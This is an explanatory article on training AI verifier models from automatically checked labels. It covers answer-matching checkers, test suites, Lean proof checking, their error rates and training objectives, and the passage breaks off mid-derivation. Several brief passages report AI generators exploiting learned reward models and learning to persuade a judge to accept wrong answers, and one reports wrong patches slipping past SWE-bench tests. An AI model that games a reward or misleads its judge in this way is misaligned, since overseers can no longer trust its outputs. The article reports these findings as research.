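# Automatically checked outcomes as training labels for AI judges and verifier models

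## What is a trained verifier, and why train one when a program can check the answer?

A verifier, or judge, is an AI model that estimates whether the work of another model, called the generator, is correct. The work may be a solution to a mathematics problem, a computer program or a proof. Developers train verifiers on many pieces of work, each labeled right or wrong. For some kinds of work, a fairly simple program called a checker can supply these labels without human review. A checker may compare a final answer with a stored one, run a suite of tests, or check a formal proof line by line.

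Training a model to imitate a checking program can be worthwhile, even though the model is less reliable, because of what the program needs in order to run. A small example shows why.

### Eight solutions, eight labels

Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6, so the answer key is 6. The problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced both the dataset and the method that later work on trained verifiers builds on.

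Suppose a generator writes eight solutions, which differ because language models pick each word partly at random. Five end in 6. One ends in 3 because it counted only one dozen per batch. Another stops at 96 and never divides. The last divides eight dozen by 16 people and answers half a cookie instead of half a dozen. The checker checks only the final number, so it labels five solutions "right" and three "wrong". If one of the five reached 6 through two mistakes that cancelled, by dividing 48 cookies among 8 people, the checker still labels it "right".

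Each solution then goes into a dataset with its problem and label. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) label a mathematics solution correct if its final answer equals the stored one, and a program correct if it passes every test case. They keep the incorrect solutions as well as the correct ones. Earlier methods that retrained a generator on its own correct solutions discarded the incorrect ones, but a verifier needs examples of both to learn to tell them apart.

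During training, the verifier learns to predict the label from the problem and the solution. It does not receive the answer key, which is used only to produce the label.

### What the checker needs and the verifier does without

A checker cannot run without an answer key, a test suite or a formal statement of what a proof must prove. A trained verifier needs only the problem and a candidate solution, so it can score work on problems nobody has solved yet, though its scores are estimates.

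*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how the estimate can go wrong. In a math problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, with 20% off for bundling those two. The bundle costs $16, so he saves $34. One candidate solution overlooked the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 and answered 42. A program that has the correct answer can reject this immediately, but a verifier has to detect the error from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues trained two verifiers. One missed the error and put the probability that the solution was correct at 0.999. The other wrote out its own working before giving a verdict, found the faulty step, and put the probability at 0.0015.

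Researchers use these words loosely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses "verifier" for answer-matching programs, test suites and language models. Some of the models it covers also read a reference answer next to the solution. This helps where literal matching fails. For example, a rule-based program may not treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*). But these models still need a reference answer, as a checker does, so verifiers that work without one are the more interesting case.

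### Kinds of verifier

Tim's two verifiers differ in how they produce a verdict. The one that failed was discriminative, which means it maps a problem and a solution directly to a number. A generative verifier writes its assessment as text, often reasoning first, and ends with "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

Verifiers also differ in how much of a solution one label covers. An outcome reward model is trained on outcome labels, one per solution, and returns a single score. (The name "reward model" comes from using the score as a reward in training.) A process reward model scores every step, so it can show where a solution goes wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained both kinds on competition mathematics. The outcome labels came automatically from the answer key. They saw no simple way to automate the step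 labels, so they paid people to produce 800,000 of them. The two distinctions are independent, and V and colleagues list generative verifiers that judge outcomes and others that judge steps.

### Why not just run the checker?

When a checker exists, developers usually just run it, and this has worked very well. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker provides the score. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open language models, introduced the term. Its training method gave a response 10 points if the checker accepted it and zero otherwise. Adding scores from a general-purpose learned reward model made the results noisier.

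Many RLVR systems use an algorithm named GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of responses to one question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. If Beth's eight solutions were such a group, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average would be 0.625. Training would push the generator towards the five solutions that scored above average and away from the three that scored below it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the model as becoming more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest. If every response in a group earns the same reward, none differs from the average, so the group provides no training signal.

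Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used GRPO with simple rule-based rewards to raise a model's score on a 2024 American competition exam from 15.6% to 77.9%. They chose not to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because the generator learns to exploit them in large-scale training and retraining them takes compute. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, make the general point that if ground-truth labels exist, one would simply use them.

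So a trained verifier has to earn its place where the checker is absent, or slow, or poor. There are four such places.

**Choosing among solutions to new problems.** In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n solutions and the verifier picks the one with the highest score. This works on new questions, for which the user has no answer key. Zhang and colleagues used it to raise the share of GSM8K test problems solved from 73% to 93.4% without changing the generator. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, applied it to software repair. They labelled attempted repairs by running tests and trained a verifier on the labels, which then chose among attempts without running any code. This raised one coding model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, from 51.6% to 62.0%, and a stronger model's from 67.0% to 74.6%. For problems with a short final answer, a simpler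 method is to take the answer the generator gives most often. Lightman and colleagues found that their outcome reward model beat this majority vote only slightly.

A trained verifier can supply a reward for problems that have no tests. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier on programs labelled by the tests of 24,000 vetted programming problems. They then had a language model invent 20,000 more problems, without tests, and trained a generator on both sets using the verifier's scores as the reward. The generator's average over four benchmarks rose from 24.96 to 39.60. With the same verifier and only the original 24,000 problems, it reached 38.56, so the problems without tests added about one point. The result shows that training on problems without tests can be stable with this verifier, whereas it collapsed with one of the two rival reward models. It does not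 yet show that such problems are a large new source of training material.

A second result from the same experiments conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' rule. On the 24,000 problems that did have tests, rewarding the generator with the tests themselves gave 37.01, slightly below the verifier's 38.56. Zhu and colleagues credit the verifier's graded score, which ranks programs that a test suite would all mark as failures. Shum and colleagues likewise report a gain of three percentage points in reinforcement learning over rewards from tests alone. They also say that some tests are too specific or unrelated to the issue being fixed. The advice to "just use the labels" seems good for short mathematical answers but less reliable for code.

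A trained verifier can replace a check that is slow to run. Matching answers takes almost no time, but running a large program's tests can take long enough to delay training, and Guo and colleagues give this as the reason they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. Zhu and colleagues' verifier took 0.31 seconds per problem to rank eight candidate programs, while a method based on tests took 3.20 seconds. The slower method spent about two thirds of its time writing the tests, so the verifier is roughly three and a half times as fast as just running them.

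Research on scalable oversight asks how people, or weaker models, can supervise models more capable than they are. In one such scheme, debate, a generator proposes an answer, a critic attacks it, and a weaker judge decides. The intended applications are tasks with no answer key. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and questions of value. Their experiment used mathematics problems so that they could check the judge's performance against a hidden answer key. Without a critic, the generator learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6%. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady. Training the generator directly on the answer key gave 77.3%.

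But the judge in that experiment was an off-the-shelf model that never trained on checked labels, as were the judges that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested on code and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A verifier trained on checked labels is a natural candidate for the judge's role, and it already fills that role in prover-verifier games, a related scheme. Neither debate study measures what this training would add.

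A verifier that does one of these jobs well may be useless at another. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved best-of-n selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as a reward in reinforcement learning, one led to steady progress and the other made the training run fail. Selection only requires that the top-scored solution be right, but reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, and the failed verifier's scores for good and bad attempts overlapped heavily.

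### False positives and false negatives

A verifier can err by accepting a wrong solution (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of *wrong* solutions that it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of *correct* solutions that it rejects. Users most want to know the chance that an accepted solution is correct, which depends on both rates and on the share of solutions that were correct to begin with.

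If a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, then from 100 solutions, 20 of them correct, it will accept 18 correct ones and 8 wrong ones. This means 69% of the solutions it accepts are correct, which is much better than the 20% from picking at random but much lower than "90% accurate" suggests. On harder problems, where only 5 solutions in 100 are correct, the figure drops to 32%, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

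Real verifiers can make one kind of error much more often than the other. The table applies two pairs of error rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey to the same 100 solutions. The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the verifiers. The wrong solutions in AceMath's test were also artificial corruptions, which may be easier to catch than a generator's own mistakes.

| Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | Correct solutions kept (of 20) | Wrong solutions kept (of 80) | Share of kept solutions that are correct |
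|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 10% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | about 12 | about 2 | 88% |
| A language-model judge on competition mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | about 17 | about 27 | 38% |

AceMath rejects two in five correct solutions, yet the solutions it accepts include the smallest share of wrong ones. When most solutions are wrong, reducing false positives improves the accepted set more than reducing false negatives does. In the worked example, halving the false positive rate raises the share of accepted solutions that are correct from 69% to 82%, while halving the false negative rate raises it only to 70%. Elasky and colleagues add that false positives are also worse for training, because they reward the generator for flawed work, whereas false negatives only withhold rewards it deserved.

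All of these counts depend on what "correct" means. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the developer wants sound reasoning as well as the right number, a right answer reached through bad steps is a false positive. By that standard, the checker produced a false positive when it approved 48 divided by 8 in the problem about Beth's cookies.

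## How do programs label solutions, and how often are the labels wrong?

Beth's cookie problem is very easy to check because its answer is the whole number 6. If the answer were one half, a generator might write 1/2, 0.5, 2/4 or "one half", and the checker would have to give all four the same label. Code and proofs are difficult to check in other ways. For all three kinds of solution, the checking procedure is short and fixed, and most wrong labels come from one or two of its steps.

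### Comparing answers

An answer checker first extracts the final answer from the solution. Developers usually instruct the generator to put the answer in a box, with a command in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. The checker copies the contents of the box and ignores the rest of the solution. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that changing only the extraction method can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

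The checker then normalises the answer, removing differences that do not affect its value. It may delete spaces and dollar signs, or convert two LaTeX spellings of the same fraction to a single form.

Finally, the program compares the answer with the answer key. The crudest method compares the two character by character. A numeric comparison converts both to decimals and accepts the answer if they are close enough, so 0.5 matches 1/2. A symbolic comparison uses a computer algebra program to test whether two expressions are equal, for example by checking whether their difference simplifies to zero, so (x + 1)² matches x² + 2x + 1. Some checkers try the three methods in turn and stop at the first match.

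In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how reliably such programs recognise a correct answer. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced. Any rejection of a rewrite is an error, so nobody has to judge the cases by hand. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

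| Checker | Share of rewrites accepted | Share that got any verdict | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | Spaces, line breaks and punctuation (74.1% of failures) |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | 100% | Spaces, line breaks and punctuation (93.0%) |
| A cascade of exact, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions it could not parse (52.0%) |
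| A string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | 100% | Spaces, line breaks and punctuation (50.3%) |

Most of these failures have little to do with mathematics. For example, both Math-Verify settings accept 1/2 but reject 1/2 followed by a full stop. The cascade never rejected a correct answer it could parse, but it crashed or stopped without a verdict on one in eight correct answers. A training pipeline that counts such cases as failures would label those answers wrong too.

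Each program's acceptance rate covers only the forms of answer that the program is meant to handle. The number of rewrites behind each rate therefore varies from 22,953 to 31,266, so Xin's description of the four programs as running on identical inputs isn't quite right. The string normaliser rejects every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set, but its 95.2% excludes both. If all four programs are scored on the same 31,266 rewrites, using Xin's own counts for the omitted forms, the acceptance rates range from about 42% to about 87%, and the string normaliser is level with the cascade.

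Xin also looked for wrong answers that the programs accept. Three of the four rejected every answer that was off by one. The fourth, the cascade, accepted all of these answers when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Its numeric comparison allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000, so 10,001 counts as equal to 10,000. Its 16% error rate over the whole test therefore reflects the share of correct answers that were that large, which was 206 of 1,287.

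All of these rates come from constructed rewrites. Xin calls them a lower bound on the false negative rate for real model output, but they could easily be too high for a generator that formats its answers cleanly. For example, a generator that never puts a full stop inside the box never triggers the most common failure.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) counted how many correct responses a common rule-based checker rejected in real model output. They sampled four responses to each of about 250,000 problems in a training set and kept the 226,000 that followed the required format but were rejected. Two language models then compared each of these with the answer key, and a response counted as correct only if both models accepted it. By this count, 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual review of 200 of these found one mistake.

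The 38.5% is the share of *rejected* responses that were correct. The paper's abstract blurs this with the false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make about a million. If nearly all of them followed the format, the checker accepted some 770,000 and wrongly rejected 87,000, which gives a false negative rate of roughly 10%. Other measurements are close to this. Gupta and Joshi list a rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on a 500-problem sample of MATH. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the average false negative rate at 14%, with over 99% of accepted answers correct.

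In Xu and colleagues' data, the most common cause of wrong labels was ordinary language in the response or the answer key. Formatting was second, and differences in notation were third, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. In one set of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected responses were correct.

Errors like these can remove hard problems from a generator's training, since GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the checker found no correct response for about 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for 35%. Their remedy, TinyV, is a small model that uses the answer key to re-examine only the answers the checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi estimate that TinyV adds 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each training step take 6% longer, but they point out that nobody has reported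 how often it accepts a wrong answer.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report annotation errors in 62% of a sample of problems about turning questions into database queries. Human labels are not clearly more accurate, since the same survey gives an error rate of about 20% for Lightman and colleagues' step labels.

### Running tests

To check a program, the checker copies the code out of the response and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage. It runs the code on each test's input and compares the output with the stored correct output. A time limit stops programs that loop forever. If the program passes every test, the checker labels it "right".

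A test suite checks a program only on the inputs in the suite. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and a program starts with 0 as the largest number so far, instead of the first number in the list. On the list 3, 7, 2 it correctly returns 7. On the list −5, −2 it returns 0, which isn't in the list. If all the tests use positive numbers, the checker will label this program "right".

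*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) found wrong solutions that had passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that was then a standard benchmark. It introduced EvalPlus, a system that generates extra test inputs, some with a language model and some by altering existing inputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, running 80 times as many tests lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. In addition, 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong.

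Those models are long out of date, but thin test suites are still in use. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, against the 105 or so that the EvalPlus project later generated for each task. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from a small open model. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. (This is a share of accepted programs, not the false positive rate.)

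The share of accepted programs that were wrong may not be 15.3%, because some of the extra tests are themselves faulty. One task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The project generated the expected outputs by running a reference solution that mistakenly replaces the longest run so far with the latest one, even when the latest is shorter. For the string "Aaa", the correct answer is 1, but the expected output is 0. In all, 48 of the task's 102 extra tests have wrong expected outputs. Another task is to check whether the brackets in a string balance. Its extra tests include an empty string, a case the task description doesn't cover.

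Zhang therefore reviewed all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones during a model's training. Of these, 47.6% were really wrong (95% interval: 36% to 61%). An earlier version of the review put the share at 68.8%, but it fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. For two other small models, the shares were 45.4% and 62.8%, the second from a less thorough review. About 15% of the programs accepted during training failed the extra tests, and about half of those were wrong, so roughly 7% of the programs labelled "right" were wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because some bugs will escape both sets of tests.

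The errors were very unevenly spread. On the 77 training tasks where the first samples had shown any leak, 45.9% of accepted programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the errors. Sixteen samples per task, taken before training, largely predicted where the false positives would fall, so an audit needs few samples.

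Rewarding wrong programs that passed the original tests did little harm to the generator. Zhang trained the same small model with the original tests as the reward and again with the extra tests, repeating each run five times. Reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but after 400 steps the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The wrong programs were mostly kinds the model already wrote before training, and their share did not grow. This result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on very short programs.

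Tests for larger programs also accept some wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which an attacker, allowed repeated attempts, got a wrong patch past the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. This figure measures how many test suites could be exploited, and an honest attempt will produce a wrong patch that passes less often. Having a language model write more tests does not easily fix this, because 61.9% of the repair tests that a model wrote in the same study were defective and rejected the reference patch. Even when the tests are good, a patch can pass them and still be one that the project's maintainers would reject.

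### Checking formal proofs

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical proof is a piece of code. A person or a language model first has to translate the problem from ordinary language into a formal statement, and the generator then writes a proof of that statement. Lean's kernel, its core proof-checking program, checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the label is "right".

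A formal proof that passes the kernel's check gives a much stronger guarantee than passing even a hundred tests, because it covers every case. But the guarantee is narrow, as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) stresses. The kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It doesn't check whether that statement means the same as the original problem, or whether the original problem was correct.

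In one of their examples, a translation into Lean looks faithful but is wrong. The problem defines a quantity P on day t as P = t² − 12t + 180 and asks on which of days 1 to 6 P equals 160. Setting P to 160 gives t² − 12t + 20 = 0, whose solutions are 2 and 10, so the answer is day 2. The Lean version states that, for a natural number t from 1 to 6, P equals 160 exactly when t is 2.

The error comes from declaring t as a natural number. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it returns zero if the result would be negative. At t = 2, Lean computes 4 − 24 as 0, adds 180 and gets 180. Because t² is smaller than 12t on all six days, P is always 180 in Lean and never 160. The formal statement is therefore false and has no proof, so a checker that relied on it would label every attempt "wrong", even if the mathematics was correct. Declaring t as an integer would fix the error.

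A mistranslation can also make a problem far too easy. An earlier version of the benchmark CombiBench included a competition problem about an infinite word with a *minimal* period N, meaning that N is the smallest positive shift that leaves the word unchanged. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period, but it did not exclude zero. A shift of zero leaves every word unchanged, so the requirement is contradictory. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove the "theorem" in a few lines without doing any of the combinatorics, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof. CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

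Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such faults on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. Most are warnings. A typical warning is that a statement divides by something that might be zero; Lean allows this and evaluates the result as zero. In a hand-labelled sample of 55 warnings, 42 pointed to a real problem. 398 of the findings have a mechanical certificate that something is wrong, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions.

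Neither total can be converted into an error rate. Several of the 13 versions are copies or revisions of one another, so one fault can count many times. Half of the 398 are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof, so a problem file that contains one may leave nothing to prove.

The effect on scores is easier to measure, at least on a small scale. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected the statements of 20 problems with certified faults, none of which two proving models had been able to solve. After the corrections, one model solved three and the other solved two. On another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the originals, and correcting them lowered the models' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can produce a plausible overall score even when many of its labels are wrong.

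People can overlook a mistranslation for a long time. Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, resolved problem 124 on the list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than Erdős intended, and people noticed the mismatch only because the proof was trivial. Language models help somewhat in finding such errors. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test, two models caught about nine in ten known faults, but at least 70% of what they flagged was a false alarm. When a model translates during training, its mistakes carry over into the labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a generator's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepts are correct.

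The software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that let some invalid proofs pass without a proper kernel check, and at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

### What wrong labels teach a verifier

A verifier trained on labels that contain errors will learn something other than the chance that a solution is correct. If the errors are random, we can work out exactly what it learns.

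Take a large batch of solutions that the verifier cannot tell apart, and let p be the share that is correct. Let a be the checker's false positive rate and b its false negative rate. The checker accepts a share 1 − b of the correct solutions and a share a of the wrong ones. The share of the batch that it labels "right" is therefore

(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

The verifier learns only from the labels, so its best prediction for any solution in the batch is this share. With a = 0.02, b = 0.10 and p = 0.5, that prediction is 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.46.

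With these error rates, the scores are slightly off, running from 0.02 for a solution that is certainly wrong to 0.90 for one that is certainly right. A developer who accepts every solution that scores above 0.5 is therefore requiring a probability of about 0.55 that the solution is right. If a and b are known, the developer can correct a score by subtracting a and dividing the result by 1 − a − b.

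As long as a + b is below 1, however, the order of the scores stays the same. A solution that is more likely to be correct gets a higher score, so best-of-n selection picks the same solution as it would with perfect labels. Even a checker that rejected 46% of correct answers, as Math-Verify's plain setting did with Xin's rewrites, would preserve the order if its errors were random. If a + b is exactly 1, every solution gets the same score and the verifier learns nothing. Above 1, the order reverses. Gupta and Joshi derive the same expression for the average reward that a generator receives, and the factor 1 − a − b appears in several of the theoretical studies they review.

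Random errors still shrink the differences between scores, so the verifier needs more examples to detect those differences. The number required grows roughly as 1 divided by (1 − a − b)², which means about 30% more examples in the case above and four times as many if a + b is 0.5. Getting the extra examples is usually practical because automatic labels cost almost nothing.

All of this assumes that errors depend only on whether the solution is correct. Suppose instead that the checker's only mistake is to reject every answer followed by a full stop, and that one correct solution in ten ends that way. The false negative rate is again 0.10, so the formula predicts a harmless rescaling. But the full stop is part of the verifier's input, so the verifier learns to assign zero to solutions that end in one and the true probability of being correct to the rest. It will then rank a solution that is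 95% likely to be correct but ends in a full stop below one that is 5% likely to be correct and doesn't. More data of the same kind will only make the verifier reproduce the checker's error more accurately.

Errors tied to a particular problem have different effects. For the mistranslated problem about P, the checker rejects everything, so a is 0 and b is 1. The labels carry no information about which solutions are better, and those training examples are wasted. A wrong answer key does more damage, because the checker rejects all the correct solutions and accepts the wrong ones that share the key's mistake. On that problem a + b is above 1, and training on the labels favors wrong solutions over correct ones.

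The measured errors look much more systematic than random. Punctuation, wording and notation cause most of the false negatives that Xin and Xu and colleagues found, and all of these are visible in the solution. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight responses to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of that. The MBPP tests accept the same wrong program every time a generator writes it.

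Those wrong programs differ visibly from correct ones. Zhang had two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read accepted programs without running them. Given one correct program and one wrong one, GPT-5.6 would score the correct one higher about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. But the original tests label both programs "right", so training on those labels pushes a verifier to score them alike. Tasks with better tests have the opposite effect because they label the same kind of bug "wrong", and most MBPP tasks showed no leak. Neither Xin nor Zhang trained a verifier on the faulty labels, so it is not clear which effect would be stronger.

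## How is a verifier trained on these labels?

After a checker labels a set of solutions, the developer chooses an objective, a formula that compares the verifier's output with the label. Training adjusts the verifier to do better on that formula. Two verifiers trained on the same labels with different objectives may rank solutions equally well, but a score of 0.7 can mean a 70% chance of correctness for one and have little meaning on its own for the other.

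Researchers have introduced new training objectives every year or two since 2021. Accuracy figures from before 2025 are outdated because they come from models far weaker than today's, but later methods still build on the earlier formulas.

### A score after every token

Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned a generator on the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. They stopped after two passes through the data because the generator's solutions became too alike after that. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the checker labelled all of them, roughly 750,000. To make the verifier, they trained a second copy of the model on these labelled solutions for one pass.

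A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token it computes a number for every entry in its vocabulary. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one vocabulary entry for the verdict and turned its number into a score, so the verifier gives a score v after every token of a solution. If c is 1 for a solution labelled "right" and 0 for one labelled "wrong", training minimises

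(v − c)², added up over the tokens of the solution, + the language-modelling loss.

The language-modelling loss trains the model to predict the next token of a solution. Adding it improved the verifier, presumably because a model that has learned what solutions usually look like can judge them more easily. Many later verifiers replace the squared error with cross-entropy, which is −log v for a right solution and −log(1 − v) for a wrong one. Cobbe and colleagues also tried cross-entropy and saw a negligible difference.

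Every token gets the label of the whole solution, even if it comes before any mistake. Suppose seven of the eight solutions to Beth's cookie problem open by counting eight dozen cookies, and five of those seven reach the correct answer, 6. The best score right after that opening is 5/7, or about 0.71. If the next line divides eight dozen by 16 without converting to single cookies, the score should drop towards zero. A verifier that gave only one score at the end of each solution learned faster at first but soon overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that scoring every token makes the verifier less likely to memorise answers. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the single-score verifier performed nearly as well as the one that scored every token.

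With 100 candidate solutions per problem, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. The verifier needed a lot of training data, and it did not help when there were few training problems.

Accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions per problem up to about 400 and then fell. If one solution in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct one, a set of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of containing such a solution, and a set of 3,200 has a 96% chance. Best-of-n selection always takes the top-scoring solution, so a larger set makes it more likely to pick one of the verifier's worst mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by taking a vote on the answer among the top three to five solutions out of 100, or about the top 30 out of 3,200.

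### Learning from pairs

A verifier can also learn from comparisons. A pairwise objective takes one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem, with scores r₁ and r₂, and minimises

−log σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the correct solution is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2. Beth's eight solutions, five right and three wrong, make 15 pairs.

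This pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two solutions' scores. The verifier therefore learns which solution is better, but its scores are not probabilities and are not necessarily comparable across problems. A problem whose solutions are all right or all wrong provides no pairs to train on.

In V-STaR, Hosseini and colleagues used a pairwise objective called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate output for the score. The score of a solution is

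r = β log (V / G),

where V is the probability that the verifier would write this solution itself, G is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model it started from, and β is a constant that controls how far the two may drift apart. Training makes the verifier more likely to write correct solutions and less likely to write wrong ones. At test time Hosseini and colleagues ranked solutions by V alone.

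V-STaR collected the solutions in three rounds of 16 per problem and retrained the generator on its correct solutions between rounds. The wrong solutions in later rounds came from a better generator and were harder to spot. Using three rounds worked better than collecting all 48 solutions in one. V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and by 4 to 12 in code. A verifier in the style of Cobbe and colleagues, trained on the same GSM8K data, could not make good use of more than four candidate solutions.

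V-STaR's verifier learns from pairs but still scores one solution at a time. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model read two solutions side by side and rate both. Comparing every pair among 16 candidates would take 120 readings. *V1* instead uses a tournament of 16 to 48 readings that mostly matches candidates with similar records. With models not specially trained as verifiers, this raised accuracy by up to 10% over rating each solution separately.

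### The probability of "Yes"

Zhang and colleagues train generative verifiers by ordinary next-token prediction. The simplest version is given a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and is trained to output "Yes" if the solution is labeled "right" and "No" if it is labeled "wrong".

The training loss on that one token is −log of the probability of the right word, which is again cross-entropy on the label. Such a verifier should do about as well as a discriminative one, and it did about as well or slightly better. The large gains came from having the verifier write out its reasoning before the verdict.

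The checker's labels contain no reasoning to learn from, so Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro to generate some. They gave it a problem, a candidate solution and a reference solution, and asked it to assess the candidate step by step. They kept only the assessments whose verdict agreed with the label. Without a reference solution, many assessments that passed this filter were poor, because a guess would agree with the label half the time. They then trained the verifier on the assessments they kept, without showing it the reference solutions.

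At test time the verifier writes 32 assessments of the same solution, and its score is the average probability of "Yes" across them. The score of 0.0015 for the solution to Tim's cable problem was calculated this way. In another problem, Carol spends four hours writing a song, two hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. A candidate solution divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and concluded that editing took 12% of her time, when it took 20%. A discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.84. The average across the 32 assessments was 0.25, which suggests that most of them caught the error but some missed it.

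With a 9-billion-parameter verifier, this design produced the rise from 73.0% to 93.4% on GSM8K. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model, did worse as a judge when Zhang and colleagues prompted it to write 32 assessments without training it for the task, so the training mattered as well as the reasoning.

In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that even the simple "Yes" verifier beat one trained with DPO, but only matched or slightly beat a discriminative one. This casts doubt on the V-STaR result, in which Hosseini, an author of both papers, had found that DPO worked better than discriminative training. The V-STaR experiments updated only a small set of added weights, which may have held the discriminative verifier back.

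Developers still take scores from output probabilities in this way. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a verifier to judge translations of problems into formal logic. The labels come from Z3, a program that can decide whether two logical formulas are equivalent. Unlike Z3, the trained verifier needs no reference translation.

### Rewarding the right verdict

A verifier trained to imitate written assessments needs another model to write them, but one trained with reinforcement learning writes its own. Each assessment ends in a verdict, and the verifier receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant way to train language-model judges. The paper uses human preferences as labels, but the method is the same when an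 automatic checker supplies the labels.

Take the solution to Beth's problem that stops at 96, which the checker labelled "wrong". The verifier writes eight assessments of it. Three end in "No" and earn 1, and five end in "Yes" and earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.375. GRPO, in its usual form, subtracts this mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. The result is called the advantage:

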